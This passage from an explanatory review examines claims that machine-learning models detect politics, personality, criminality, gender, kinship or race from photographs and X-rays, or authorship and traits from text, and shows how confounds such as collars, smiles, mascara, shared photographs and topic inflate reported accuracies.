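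Kosinski and his co-authors reply that a link between faces and politics should not be controversial, because it could arise in at least three ways. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant, and that person may gradually become more dominant. Genes, hormones or upbringing may influence both the face and political views. Political and psychological traits may also change the face over time, through diet, drinking or frequent smiling.

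This reply makes a link plausible, but it does not show which of the three the model detected. It also undermines the paper's summary for the public, which describes the features as "inherent facial characteristics". If conservatives and liberals look different because they eat and drink differently, the difference would remain after using face wipes and putting on a black T-shirt, but it would not be inherent.

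### A shirt collar in Denmark

Photographs of politicians provide a further test, although candidates choose their own pictures. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, trained neural networks on about 3,300 candidates in Denmark's 2017 local elections. They classified candidates as left- or right-wing by party. They converted the pictures to black and white, because red and blue stand for the left and right in Danish politics, and cropped them around the face.

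Their heat maps for women highlighted the face, but those for men also highlighted the shirt collar. When the researchers cropped the men's pictures more tightly to remove the collar and retrained the network, its accuracy for men fell from 65% to 61%, the same as for women. These figures are accuracies, not AUCs. Under the same assumptions as before, the laboratory correlation of .22 would give an accuracy of about 59%.

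The test samples were small, however. Judging from the share of women among the candidates, they included roughly 340 men and 150 women. The fall from 65% to 61% would therefore amount to about 14 men, and the figure for women has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points. On a separate set of members of parliament, the networks scored 61% for women and 57% for men.

Rasmussen and colleagues also found that the faces the networks rated as right-wing tended to look happier, with correlations of .17 for men and .15 for women. Among women, these faces also scored as more attractive (.11), but masculine face shape made no difference to the ratings of men. Smiling is a form of self-presentation, and candidates on the left and right may have different reasons to smile. The networks may therefore have used smiles, although correlations this small suggest that they used other cues too.

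An earlier study, *Understanding the Political Ideology of Legislators from Social Media Images* (2019), reached 59% accuracy using American legislators' social media photographs. Those photographs included other people, objects and events, so the result is even weaker evidence about faces.

### Personality from LinkedIn photographs

Claims about personality rest mainly on uncontrolled photographs. In the best-known recent example, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) analysed the LinkedIn pictures of 96,909 people with an American MBA. They used an existing algorithm, trained on volunteers' photographs and questionnaire answers, to score each face on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

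The researchers then tested whether these scores predicted careers. They ranked people by the combination of traits that best predicted pay and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. In their first job after the MBA, men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more and women 11.8% more. The gaps fell to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women after the researchers controlled for business school, graduation year, race, age, attractiveness, glasses, facial expression, blur and signs of digital editing.

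Those are more controls than most face studies use, but they do not cover everything a LinkedIn picture can show. Clothing, the photographer's skill and signs of social class could all be related to a career. The career may also affect the picture, since a bank or consulting firm may pay for its employees' portraits.

To check whether the scores were stable, the researchers compared 273 people's LinkedIn pictures with their business school directory pictures, taken eight years earlier on average. Someone who scored one point higher than another person in the directory picture scored 0.57 to 0.69 points higher on LinkedIn, depending on the trait. The algorithm therefore responds to something that lasts, which could be face shape but also weight or a habitual smile.

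The paper also reports slopes of 0.93 to 0.96 when the fitted line has to pass through zero. These slopes are very little evidence that the two sets of scores are related. All the scores cluster around 0.5, so even two unrelated sets with the same average and spread would give a slope of about 0.95.

Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* objects that none of the graduates took a personality test, and that the researchers inferred race, age and attractiveness rather than asking people. The paper answers the first point by citing the algorithm's developers, who had compared its scores with questionnaires in their own sample and found correlations between .14 and .36. But even at .36, personality as measured by the questionnaire accounts for only 13% of the variation in the photo score, and whatever accounts for the other 87% could be what predicts pay.

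Among men, the photo scores for conscientiousness and extraversion correlated at .70, but among women they correlated at only .03. A likely explanation is that the separate models for men and women rely on different visual cues, since the traits themselves are unlikely to be almost the same thing in men and unrelated in women.

Pay was also an estimate, which the data company Revelio Labs calculated from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two people who match on all of these get the same estimate, whatever they earn. The study therefore shows that photo scores predict what kind of job people hold, but it doesn't show whether they predict who earns more among colleagues in the same job.

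In a 2026 version, Guenzel and colleagues add that people tend to enter occupations that value the traits inferred from their photographs. They present the work as a study of what such scores can predict, and warn that using the scores in hiring would raise concerns about discrimination and autonomy. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, acknowledges in *Can your face predict your salary* that the way people present themselves in photographs may be part of the link. The evidence supports that more modest claim, but it does not yet show that the algorithm measures personality from the shape of the face.

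### Vision-language models and famous faces

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can guess someone's politics from a portrait without special training. *I Replicated a Famous Political Psychology Experiment*, a 2026 post on the elmerdata.ai blog, describes giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 grey, tightly cropped portraits of 100 members of the US Congress. The model named the right party for 76% of them, while people in an earlier experiment on Senate candidates were right about 57% of the time.

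Members of Congress are a poor choice for this test because the model may recognise them and recall their party. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could identify leading politicians in Instagram stories with an error rate of about 11.5%. The blog's author removed names and backgrounds but did not check whether Claude could identify the people. Claude got 24 wrong, so it evidently did not recognise everyone and name their party correctly, but recognising even a few dozen would have raised its score considerably.

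Demographics could explain much of the rest. Claude labelled 46 of the 50 Republicans correctly but mislabelled 20 of the 50 Democrats as Republicans. White men make up a much larger share of Republicans in Congress than of Democrats, so a model that called most white men Republican would make this kind of error. The author did not match the two groups on race, gender or age, and cautions that the result does not show a difference in facial structure.

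Computer-generated faces avoid the problem of recognition because they don't belong to real people. In *Demographic Biases in Political Ideology Attribution by Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) placed such faces on identical campaign advertisements with no political content and asked GPT-4o mini for each candidate's views. The model labelled Black candidates liberal or very liberal in 59% of its answers, compared with 30% for white candidates, and never labelled a Black candidate conservative. It labelled women liberal or very liberal in 58% of its answers, compared with 31% for men.

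These candidates had no politics to detect, so the model was applying what it had learned about race and gender. On real politicians, the same stereotypes would often produce the right answer. To test whether such a model can find anything more in a face, researchers would need photographs of private individuals matched on race and gender.

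## Which image disputes have been resolved, and what resolved them?

Researchers still do not know which cues in a photograph produce the scores for sexual orientation and politics. They have made more progress on some other claims about images by identifying a particular artifact and then measuring or removing it. Critics used this approach to undermine claims that a model could recognise criminals from ID photographs, women from their irises and relatives from their faces. The claim that a model can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray has survived many controls, but nobody has fully identified the signal.

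### Criminality from ID photographs

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defended an experiment that had caused an outcry. They had collected ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom they labelled as criminals, and trained four kinds of classifier to tell the two groups apart. The most accurate, a neural network, was right 89.51% of the time and had an AUC of 0.95. Labelling every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time. They also reported that the criminals had more curved upper lips, eyes set slightly closer together, and a narrower angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth.

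Critics suspected that the network had learned to detect smiles. A slight smile straightens the upper lip and pulls the corners of the mouth apart, so slight smiles among the non-criminals would produce two of the three reported differences. Critics also noticed that only some of the men wore white-collared shirts.

Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped the pictures to the face before training, but their original paper describes a crop that included the upper neck, so traces of a collar may have remained. They conceded that they had no data on the men's social class, and guessed that accuracy would fall if they could control for it. Their Chinese students and colleagues could not see a smile in the composite faces of the non-criminals, even when prompted, and found those faces only "somewhat more relaxed". But a relaxed face is also an expression, and Wu and Zhang accepted that they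 had not controlled for such faint differences in expression.

The two groups' photographs also came from different sources. The criminals' pictures were government ID portraits that the researchers got from the police. Most of the others were portraits that organisations such as estate agents and law firms had commissioned for their websites. Someone posing for an employer's website has more reason to look friendly than someone posing for an ID card.

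Wu and Zhang had run two checks of their own. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the classifiers, average accuracy fell to 48%. This showed that the classifiers had not simply memorised a small dataset, but it could not reveal an artifact of where the photographs came from, because random labels no longer match the source. They also added visible noise to the pictures to mask any traces of particular cameras. The network's accuracy fell to 77%, and classifiers that used only the positions of facial points scored 77–79%. Camera traces were therefore probably not the whole explanation. This test could not rule out smiling as an explanation, though, because a smile moves the facial points.

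Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, argue that a network would use any difference between police photographs and web photographs, because that difference would match the labels perfectly. They demonstrated the problem on data like that used by Hashemi and Hall, who had claimed 97% accuracy. All of Hashemi and Hall's "criminals" were mugshots from a US government database, digitised from paper prints with one model of camera. Their "non-criminals" came from five other collections.

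Bowyer and his co-authors trained a simple classifier, which used only the directions of edges in each picture, to separate the same database's mugshots from faces in a well-known collection of web photographs. It was right 95.86% of the time. Because it could have achieved this by learning what criminals look like, they also applied it to 689 pictures from a third collection, FERET, whose subjects they expected to have almost no criminal convictions. It labelled 63% of them as criminals. One of the 97% study's authors later told them that the journal and the authors had agreed to retract it.

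Nobody has run the same test on Wu and Zhang's photographs, so the case against their result rests on the study's design and their own concessions. These are enough to dismiss the 89.51% as evidence about criminals' faces, but they don't prove that convicted people look the same on average as everyone else. Bowyer and colleagues cite a Cornell University study that took both groups' photographs from the same source and found that people could tell the groups apart slightly better than chance. Its author thought that information other than the face probably had a significant influence on participants' decisions.

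Bowyer and his co-authors also argue that no general "criminality" classifier is possible. They imagine five photographs of one man, taken before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release, and ask which should count as criminal. This is a good argument against a lasting criminal face, but it does not exclude a weak statistical link between faces and convictions, which could arise if poverty affected both or if courts were harsher on people with certain faces. To test for such a link, they suggest comparing identical twins when only one has a criminal record, or similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph.

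Wu and Zhang also responded to fears that the police might use such a classifier. They calculated that, with a crime rate of 0.36%, a man it flagged would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. This calculation assumes the classifier's error rates are accurate, so it doesn't address doubts about which cue the classifier used.

### Gender from the iris, or from mascara

Several teams had reported that software could tell men from women by the texture of the iris, the coloured ring of the eye, with accuracy as high as 96.67%. In *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?*, Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017) suspected two artifacts, because some earlier researchers had put pictures of the same people in both the training and test sets, and none had systematically studied the effect of make-up.

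They measured the first problem by testing their classifier on two datasets. On one, where the same people could appear in both the training and test sets, it was right 77% of the time on average and could reach 100% on a single random split. On the other, which had no such overlap, it averaged 61%.

Researchers checked 3,000 near-infrared pictures of the eyes of 1,500 people for mascara or eyeliner. Just over 60% of the women's pictures showed make-up, and none of the men's did. Make-up can affect a picture of the iris because the software that cuts out the iris often leaves in some eyelashes, which mascara makes thicker and darker. A rule based on average brightness alone could tell men from women with make-up more than 60% of the time, but it did no better than guessing when the women wore none.

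The researchers then trained a classifier on the "occlusion mask", a black-and-white map of where eyelids and lashes cover the iris. The mask contains no iris texture, yet the classifier was right about 60% of the time, close to the scores from the iris pictures. The best texture method reached 66%. Tripling the resolution of the pictures did not help a neural network, which would be surprising if the network relied on fine texture.

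Kuehlkamp and Bowyer ran a stricter test in *Predicting Gender From Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems* (2018). They assembled 6,240 pictures of 2,005 people and measured how often eyelids or lashes covered each point of the iris. They applied the same mask to every picture so that its shape could not reveal gender. Accuracy in predicting gender was 64.2% without a mask. It fell to 56.8% as they hid more of the points that lashes tend to cover, and to 53.4% when they kept only the points that were visible at least 99% of the time.

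Accuracy might have fallen only because less of the picture was left, so they compared a mostly uncovered part of the iris with an area of similar size outside it. The area outside the iris predicted gender better. They also retrained a network without the women who wore make-up, and its accuracy on iris pictures fell from 63.4% to 56.3%. This training set was smaller, but training on a set of men and women with make-up, which was also smaller, gave 61.6%.

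These tests remove the support for the scores above 90%. A small difference in iris texture is still possible, since 53.4% is slightly above chance and the strictest mask also hid some of the iris itself. Make-up was also not the only cue around the eye, since a network trained only on men and women without make-up was still right 69% of the time when the surrounding skin, lids and lashes were visible.

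### Relatives cropped from the same photograph

In kinship verification, a model sees two faces and decides whether the people are closely related. Many researchers built their test collections by cropping parents and children out of family photographs. Two faces from one photograph share lighting, background, blur and colour tone, so a model can match the photographs instead of the people. An earlier team showed that comparing only the average colour of the two crops did about as well as published kinship methods on two popular collections, and recommended that researchers stop using those collections.

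Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *From Same Photo*, tested this cue alone by training a network to tell whether two faces came from the same photograph. They searched the web for groups of people who were unlikely to be related, with terms such as "business meeting" and "school students", and found 24,827 usable photographs. For the negative examples, they replaced one face in a pair with a face from another photograph. On new group photographs, the network had an AUC of 0.98.

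They then tested it on five kinship benchmarks without training it on relatives. If it judged that two faces came from the same photograph, they counted this as a prediction that the people were related. The table compares its accuracy with results other researchers had published.

| Benchmark | Same-photo detector | Average kinship model | Best kinship model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8% | 78.3% | 96.9% | 71.0% |
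| KinFaceW-II | 90.2% | 82.0% | 97.1% | 74.0% |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7% | 79.2% | 94.4% | 67.2% |
| TSKinFace | 88.6% | 85.7% | 93.4% | 79.5% |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6% | 67.2% | 74.9% | not available |

A detector that had never been trained to recognize family relationships beat the average kinship model on two of the benchmarks, and beat people on all four benchmarks that had a human score. Dawson and colleagues tuned it slightly by choosing the crop size and cutoff that worked best on each benchmark, but this could hardly account for 90.2%.

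The detector may also have learned some cues to age and ancestry, because its training pairs would have reflected the fact that people in a school or business photograph are often more alike in both than two random strangers. Some of its success with relatives could therefore come from shared ancestry. The benchmarks would still be flawed, because shared ancestry is not family resemblance either.

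Dawson and his co-authors conclude that existing models probably explain only a small part of kinship and rely mainly on whether two faces come from the same photograph. The first claim is plausible for KinFaceW-II, but their experiment does not show what other teams' models used. The best models beat the shared-photograph detector by 5 to 20 percentage points, and nobody has shown how much of that margin comes from family resemblance and how much from age, ancestry or better detection of shared photographs.

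The flaw is no longer in dispute. *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (2020) accepts that relatives' faces often came from the same pictures, and adds that the creators of Families in the Wild had considered the problem from the start. The detector's low score on that collection is consistent with this. To fix the flaw, Dawson and his co-authors proposed running such a detector on every new collection and either removing the same-photo pairs or including an equal number of same-photo pairs of unrelated people.

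### Race from X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. On chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.97–0.99 when the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and 0.91–0.98 when they came from a different one. The networks also predicted race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

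The researchers expected readers to suspect a confound and tested many possible ones. The table gives some of the results for chest X-rays.

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays of patients with no recorded disease | 0.91–0.95 |
| X-rays with the brightness of dense bone removed | 0.94–0.96 |
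| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

None of the confound-only baselines came close to the image models, which still scored 0.92–0.99 among patients of similar body mass. In most cases, the image models did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They also kept working after a filter removed everything except fine detail, leaving pictures that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. The models still scored above chance when the researchers reduced the images to 4 by 4 pixels.

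When the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, which is less consistent with their other results. Balancing a dataset often means discarding much of it, which could explain the drop, but the researchers don't discuss the drop in their main results. They also acknowledge a weakness in the bone test. They capped image brightness at 60% and could not check whether some bone remained visible.

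These controls make it very unlikely that the networks relied only on weight, recorded disease or one small region, but they do not show what the networks did use. Kuehlkamp and his co-authors could mark the mascara in each picture, and Dawson's team could build a detector for shared photographs. Gichoya's team had no specific artifact left to test, and a model could combine many cues that each predict race poorly alone. They nevertheless state in their abstract that the result is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race", which the evidence supports only for the proxies they measured.

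According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), Lotter found in 2024 that technical settings for taking X-rays, such as the position from which the image is taken, contribute substantially to a model's ability to detect race. Lotter also reported that correcting for such factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, in which a diagnostic model misses disease more often in some groups than in others.

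A difference in how X-rays were taken casts doubt on Gichoya and her co-authors' presumption that two of their hospital collections used the same imaging process for everyone, regardless of race. In the chest X-rays examined by *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9% of White patients' images were taken from front to back, compared with 68.9% of Black patients'. Hospitals often use this view for people too ill to stand. If a model guessed race from the view alone, its AUC would be 0.5 + (0.759 − 0.689) / 2, or about 0.535. View position alone therefore cannot explain an AUC of 0.97, although it may act together with exposure, image processing and other settings.

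In the same study, experts described how X-rays changed as a classifier became more confident that the patient was Black. They noticed that the bones stood out more, the collarbones sat lower relative to the top of the lungs, and the upper lung was smaller. The change in the bones could reflect a real average difference in mineral density, but the position of the collarbones also depends on posture and the angle of the beam. These features are worth testing directly, and they show why it is hard to separate a patient's anatomy from the way the hospital took the X-ray.

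Brightness is another candidate. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the images' structure and kept only the number of pixels at each shade of grey. According to Sutariya and Petersen, race was still detectable. Both body tissue and machine settings affect those counts, so the result narrows down where the information is but doesn't show what causes it.

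Researchers have had more success changing a suspected cue directly in other kinds of scan. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, tried to predict race from ultrasound videos of the heart. A model trained at Stanford predicted race with AUCs of only 0.63–0.71 on patients from another hospital, but it could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.85. The researchers then varied the balance of men and women among White and non-White patients. As the White group moved towards being all men and the non-White group towards being all women, the AUC for "race" rose towards 0.84, the AUC for predicting sex.

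This proves that a model can predict race by way of sex. But matching the groups on sex lowered the AUC only from 0.59 to 0.57, so sex may not explain much of the score in ordinary data. Patients' other illnesses are a more promising explanation, since a model given only a list of diagnoses scored 0.62. Duffy and colleagues caution that they cannot extend their findings to other types of imaging, and in Gichoya's X-rays the measured confounds fell much further short of the image models' performance at predicting race.

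*An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a 2025 study of Black and White participants in the UK Biobank health project, found that classifiers predicting race from heart MRI scans mainly used areas outside the heart. When the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart, accuracy fell almost to chance. This settles where most of the signal was in those scans, but not which property of the surrounding tissue or image produced it.

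A model that can detect race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. To see how much racial information a diagnostic model retains, Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, froze it, and then trained a small classifier to predict race from its output. The classifier's AUC was 0.64, far below that of networks trained to detect race. They had taken several precautions against bias, such as using only frontal views.

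They then cropped the X-rays to the lungs. On images from a second hospital, the AUC for race fell from 0.62 to 0.59 with almost no loss of diagnostic performance, and they concluded that cropping can reduce the racial information in a model. But on images from the first hospital, the AUC did not fall (it was 0.639 before cropping and 0.641 after). The cropped model may therefore have retained just as much information about race, in a form that transferred less well to the second hospital.

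## Do text classifiers read an author's style or the topic?

Most text classifiers use both style and topic, and the balance depends largely on how researchers collected the texts. Topic is easier to control for than most confounds in photographs, because researchers can compare texts by one person on different subjects or by different people on the same subject. Tests that use these comparisons show that common classifiers rely heavily on topic when it helps, though some can still recognise style when it doesn't.

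### How stylometry works

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to work out who wrote a text. In 1887, Thomas Mendenhall showed that authors differ in how often they use words of each length. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace did the first computational study in 1963, counting function words in the disputed *Federalist* papers. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "to", hold sentences together and reveal little about the topic.

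Researchers have since added other measurements. Character sequences, such as the "our" in "colour", capture spelling and word endings, but they also pick up pieces of topic words, such as the "comp" in "computer". Programs measure syntax by labeling each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech and counting sequences of these labels.

The newest method is to train a neural network to give texts similar embeddings if they share an author and different ones if they don't. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) did this with 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million people.

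That training goal doesn't require the network to use style. Man and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly attributes a text to Arthur Conan Doyle because it has learned to associate him with detective fiction. The same can happen with groups. If most of the women's texts in a dataset come from a parenting forum and most of the men's from a car forum, a classifier trained to predict gender can label most of the texts correctly just by telling the forums apart.

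### Switching the topics

A common precaution is to test a model on topics absent from its training data. Accuracy usually falls, but this could be because the model relied on topic or because it is poor at recognising style. *The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) introduces a test designed to separate these explanations.

The experiment used 508 *Guardian* articles by 13 authors on four topics. Each round divided 12 of the authors into two groups of six. A model might train on the first group's articles about politics and the second group's about society, then be tested with the topics swapped. A model that relies on topic will tend to attribute an article to someone in the wrong group, while one that is merely bad at recognising style should also confuse authors within a group.

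| What the model used | Correct author | Wrong author, same group | Wrong author, other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Words and word sequences | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% |
| 371 stylometric features | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% |
| Stylometric features and parts of speech | 79.6% | 8.4% | 12.1% |
| The same, plus word sequences with rare words masked | 83.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
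| BERT, a 2018 language model, tuned to each author | 52.1% | 8.4% | 39.6% |

Word sequences and stylometric features were about equally accurate but produced different errors. For any article, six of the 11 wrong authors are in the other group, so about 55% of errors should fall in that group if they are unrelated to topic. The actual share was 57% with stylometric features, 79% with word sequences and over 80% with BERT.

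An ordinary test on new topics did not reveal this difference. BERT and a model using only parts of speech both scored 71% on that test, although BERT made more than twice as many errors across groups when the topics were switched. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) examines another weakness of tests on new topics, which is that information about topic can leak into a test that is supposed to exclude it.

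### The same passages in different words

In the topic confusion task, topic and group are completely linked during training. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of that link. They used English translations of the Bible, which express the same content in different words, and trained a model to classify five-verse passages by translation. They mainly compared the American Standard Version with the Darby Bible.

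They measured how much content the translations share in a dataset as

α = 1 − I(C;S) / H(S)

where C is the passage and S is the style, here the translation. H(S) is the entropy of the style, meaning how uncertain we are about the translation before we see the text. With two equally common translations, it is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. I(C;S) is the mutual information, the amount of that uncertainty that disappears once we know which passage the text is. The fraction is therefore the share of the uncertainty that content removes, and α is the share that remains.

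Suppose there are 100 passages and two translations, and we want α = 0.4. Each translation gets 50 passages, 20 that both share and 30 that only it has, and the remaining 20 passages go unused. Of the 100 texts in the dataset, knowing the passage identifies the translation for 60 and leaves one bit of uncertainty for the other 40. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 bits, so I(C;S) is 0.6 and α = 1 − 0.6/1 = 0.4. Someone who ignored the wording but knew which translation had which passages could label 80% of the texts correctly on average, getting all of the 60 right and half of the 40 by guessing.

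The translations share no passages at α = 0 and all of them at α = 1. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, at six values of α and tested each trained model at all six values.

| α in training | Accuracy at the same α | Accuracy at α = 1, where content doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
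| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The model trained at α = 0 scored highest on matched data but lowest once content no longer helped, when it did little better than chance. A researcher who ran only the usual held-out test would have picked the model that had learned the least about style. The model trained at α = 1 scored 86–89% at every level.

The test passages were new to the models, so the model trained at α = 0 could not simply have memorised which translation contained which passage. A more likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues assigned the unshared passages in sequence, which would have given one translation mostly earlier books of the Bible and the other mostly later ones in both the training and test data. The model could then have learned to associate kings and sacrifices with one translation and apostles with the other. Topic shortcuts in ordinary data work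 the same way. α describes this cue imperfectly because it counts only exact matches between passages and ignores similarity between different ones, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The model sometimes learned style despite the shortcut. With five translations, the accuracy of the model trained at α = 0 fell from 96.0% to 52.1%, still far above the 20% expected from guessing.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much content each trained model retained. They froze the model, took the 256 numbers it computed for each passage just before giving its answer, and trained a linear probe on them to match the same passage across two translations. The probe found the right passage more than 70% of the time for models trained at α = 0, but less than 10% of the time for those trained at α = 1. All the models started with plenty of information about content, and those trained at high α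 gradually lost it. The probe alone cannot show that a model uses the content it retains, but the drop from 94.9% to 55.3% shows that the model trained at α = 0 did.

The experiment tested one type of model on one unusual kind of text. Liu and colleagues excluded translations with obvious quirks, such as very archaic language, and others that were nearly identical. The accuracy of about 87% therefore reflects how different the chosen translations were, and is weak evidence of how recognisable a Reddit user's style is.

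### Two sides of one phone call

Phone calls are a natural way to control for topic because both speakers discuss the same things. *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith, 2023) used transcripts of calls in which strangers talked for about ten minutes on an assigned subject, such as whether they preferred eating at home or in a restaurant. A model received one side of each of two calls and had to judge whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers removed the first five utterances of each transcript because speakers gave their names there, which had made the task easier.

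They created three levels of difficulty. With no topic control, they paired transcripts regardless of subject. At the moderate level, two transcripts from the same speaker had different assigned subjects, while two from different speakers had the same one. The strict level kept those same-speaker pairs but took each different-speaker pair from the two sides of a single call.

In *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*, Aggazzotti and Smith (2025) later trained a stylometric classifier for the same task, a logistic regression on thousands of features, including function words, character sequences and parts of speech. The table compares it with LUAR, a network trained on a million people's Reddit comments and used here without further training. The figures are for transcripts with no capital letters and little punctuation.

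| Topic control | Nouns in common: same speaker / different speakers | LUAR, AUC | Stylometric classifier, AUC | Stylometric classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% / 8.9% | 80% | 82% | 70% |
| Moderate | 11.2% / 12.0% | 71% | 82% | 68% |
| Strict | 11.2% / 20.3% | 55% | 86% | 73% |

(At the strict level, always answering "same speaker" would be right 63% of the time. Another version of the classifier had AUCs of 83–86% but was right only 50–54% of the time. Its cut-off must have been badly placed, since the AUC does not depend on one.)

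LUAR's fall almost to chance suggests that it had relied on topic. The stylometric classifier did best at the strictest level, but this probably reflects topic rather than style. At that level, two transcripts about the same thing always came from different people, so a model could treat a difference in topic as evidence that the speaker was the same. Aggazzotti and Smith found that their classifier did this with large differences in the use of words such as "family" and "computer".

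The effect was even clearer in SBERT, a model built to capture meaning. Without further training, its AUC on the strict trials was 28%, well below chance, because it rated the two sides of a call as similar. After Aggazzotti and colleagues trained a classifier on SBERT's output using strict trials, the AUC rose to 94%, but the same classifier scored only 53% on trials without topic control. The strict trials had replaced one topic shortcut with its reverse, in which a shared topic indicated different speakers. To remove both shortcuts, researchers would need same-speaker and different-speaker pairs with the same mix of matching and non-matching topics.

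One of their results is better evidence of a personal style. They trained a classifier on LUAR's output using trials without topic control, and it reached an AUC of 75% on the strict trials. It could not have learned the reversed shortcut from its training trials, and relying on the ordinary shortcut would have lowered its score. Some of the 75% may come from personal facts, since a parent may mention their children whatever the subject. But people also tend to adapt their speech to the person they are talking to, which would make two speakers on the same call harder to tell apart. In Aggazzotti and Smith's trials without topic control, the most useful features included "um", "er", "mhm" and laughter, which have little to do with any topic.

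### Gender, age and personality on Reddit

Traits are harder to study than authorship because a researcher can compare one author's writing on two topics, but usually can't compare the same author's writing with and without a trait.

Some evidence suggests that people who share a trait write alike. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, trained classifiers to attribute Reddit comments to their authors. They then removed the true author from the candidates, so every answer was wrong. The classifiers tended to choose someone who shared the true author's gender, age group or native language. Part of this tendency could come from shared topics rather than shared style.

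Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, predicted such traits directly, using more than a million Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender, age, country or Myers–Briggs type on the site. (Myers–Briggs is a personality questionnaire that sorts people by four either/or preferences, such as introverted or extraverted.) They turned the comments into embeddings and trained simple classifiers on particular combinations of trait and subreddit (a Reddit forum). Working within a subreddit holds the broad topic roughly constant.

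The results look stronger than they are because they are reported as the improvement in macro-F1 over always guessing the more common class. Macro-F1 is the average over the two classes of a score that combines precision and recall. When the classes are equally common, always giving one answer has a macro-F1 of about 0.33. Tossing a coin scores about 0.50, so it would count as an improvement of 0.17.

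The average improvement was 0.25 for gender and for living in the United States, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20–0.23 for the four personality preferences. If the classes were balanced, as the researchers generally intended, these figures correspond to macro-F1 scores of about 0.54–0.59. That is a weak signal, though each prediction may have been based on only a short comment.

The results varied by subreddit. The largest improvement was 0.44, for identifying people under 25 in r/bipolar. The smallest was 0.02, for the "thinking" preference in r/ftm, a forum for transgender men, where the result was probably worse than a coin toss. Introversion was harder to predict from the short, joking comments in r/teenagers than from the long arguments in a forum about Donald Trump. Some of the weakest results came from r/ISTP, a forum for one Myers–Briggs type.

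Forums about money gave some of the strongest results, and Agarwalla and Sayer suggest that people there describe their circumstances, for example by writing "I'm a single male". A classifier that picks up this phrase is using a gender the writer stated, not inferring it from style or topic. Removing such statements would have been a useful check.

Agarwalla and Sayer chose which combinations to study partly because they had looked promising in earlier runs, so their averages are probably too high for Reddit as a whole. They also don't mention splitting the data by author, so a classifier could have recognised frequent commenters by their favourite subjects. Wyss and Overdorf add that trait classifiers generally fit the kind of text they were trained on too closely, which would limit their use on other kinds of text.

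### Politicians and ordinary Twitter users

Political classifiers are an older example of how the choice of people studied can inflate a score. By 2013, several teams had reported over 90% accuracy at telling Democrats from Republicans on Twitter. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, noticed that these teams had mostly studied politicians and people who announced their politics in their profiles.

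The study compared three groups of American users: 397 politicians, 1,837 people who stated their politics in their profiles, and 262 "modest" users who mentioned politics without declaring a side. To find the modest users, the researchers started with 10,000 ordinary users and kept those who had used political hashtags that both parties used about equally. If they had selected people by partisan hashtags, the classifier could have used those hashtags to predict their politics.

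| Trained on | Tested on politicians | Tested on declared partisans | Tested on modest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| Declared partisans | 62% | 84% | 69% |
| Modest users | 54% | 57% | 68% |

Accuracy fell from 91% for politicians to 68% for modest users (65% in the abstract), even when the classifier had trained on the same kind of person. Always answering "Democrat" would have been right for 60% of the modest users. Topic probably accounts for much of the fall, because modest users from different parties have more subjects in common than politicians do. Cohen and Ruths used a program to find the topics typical of each party, and the overlap between the parties was 37% among politicians and 61% among modest users.

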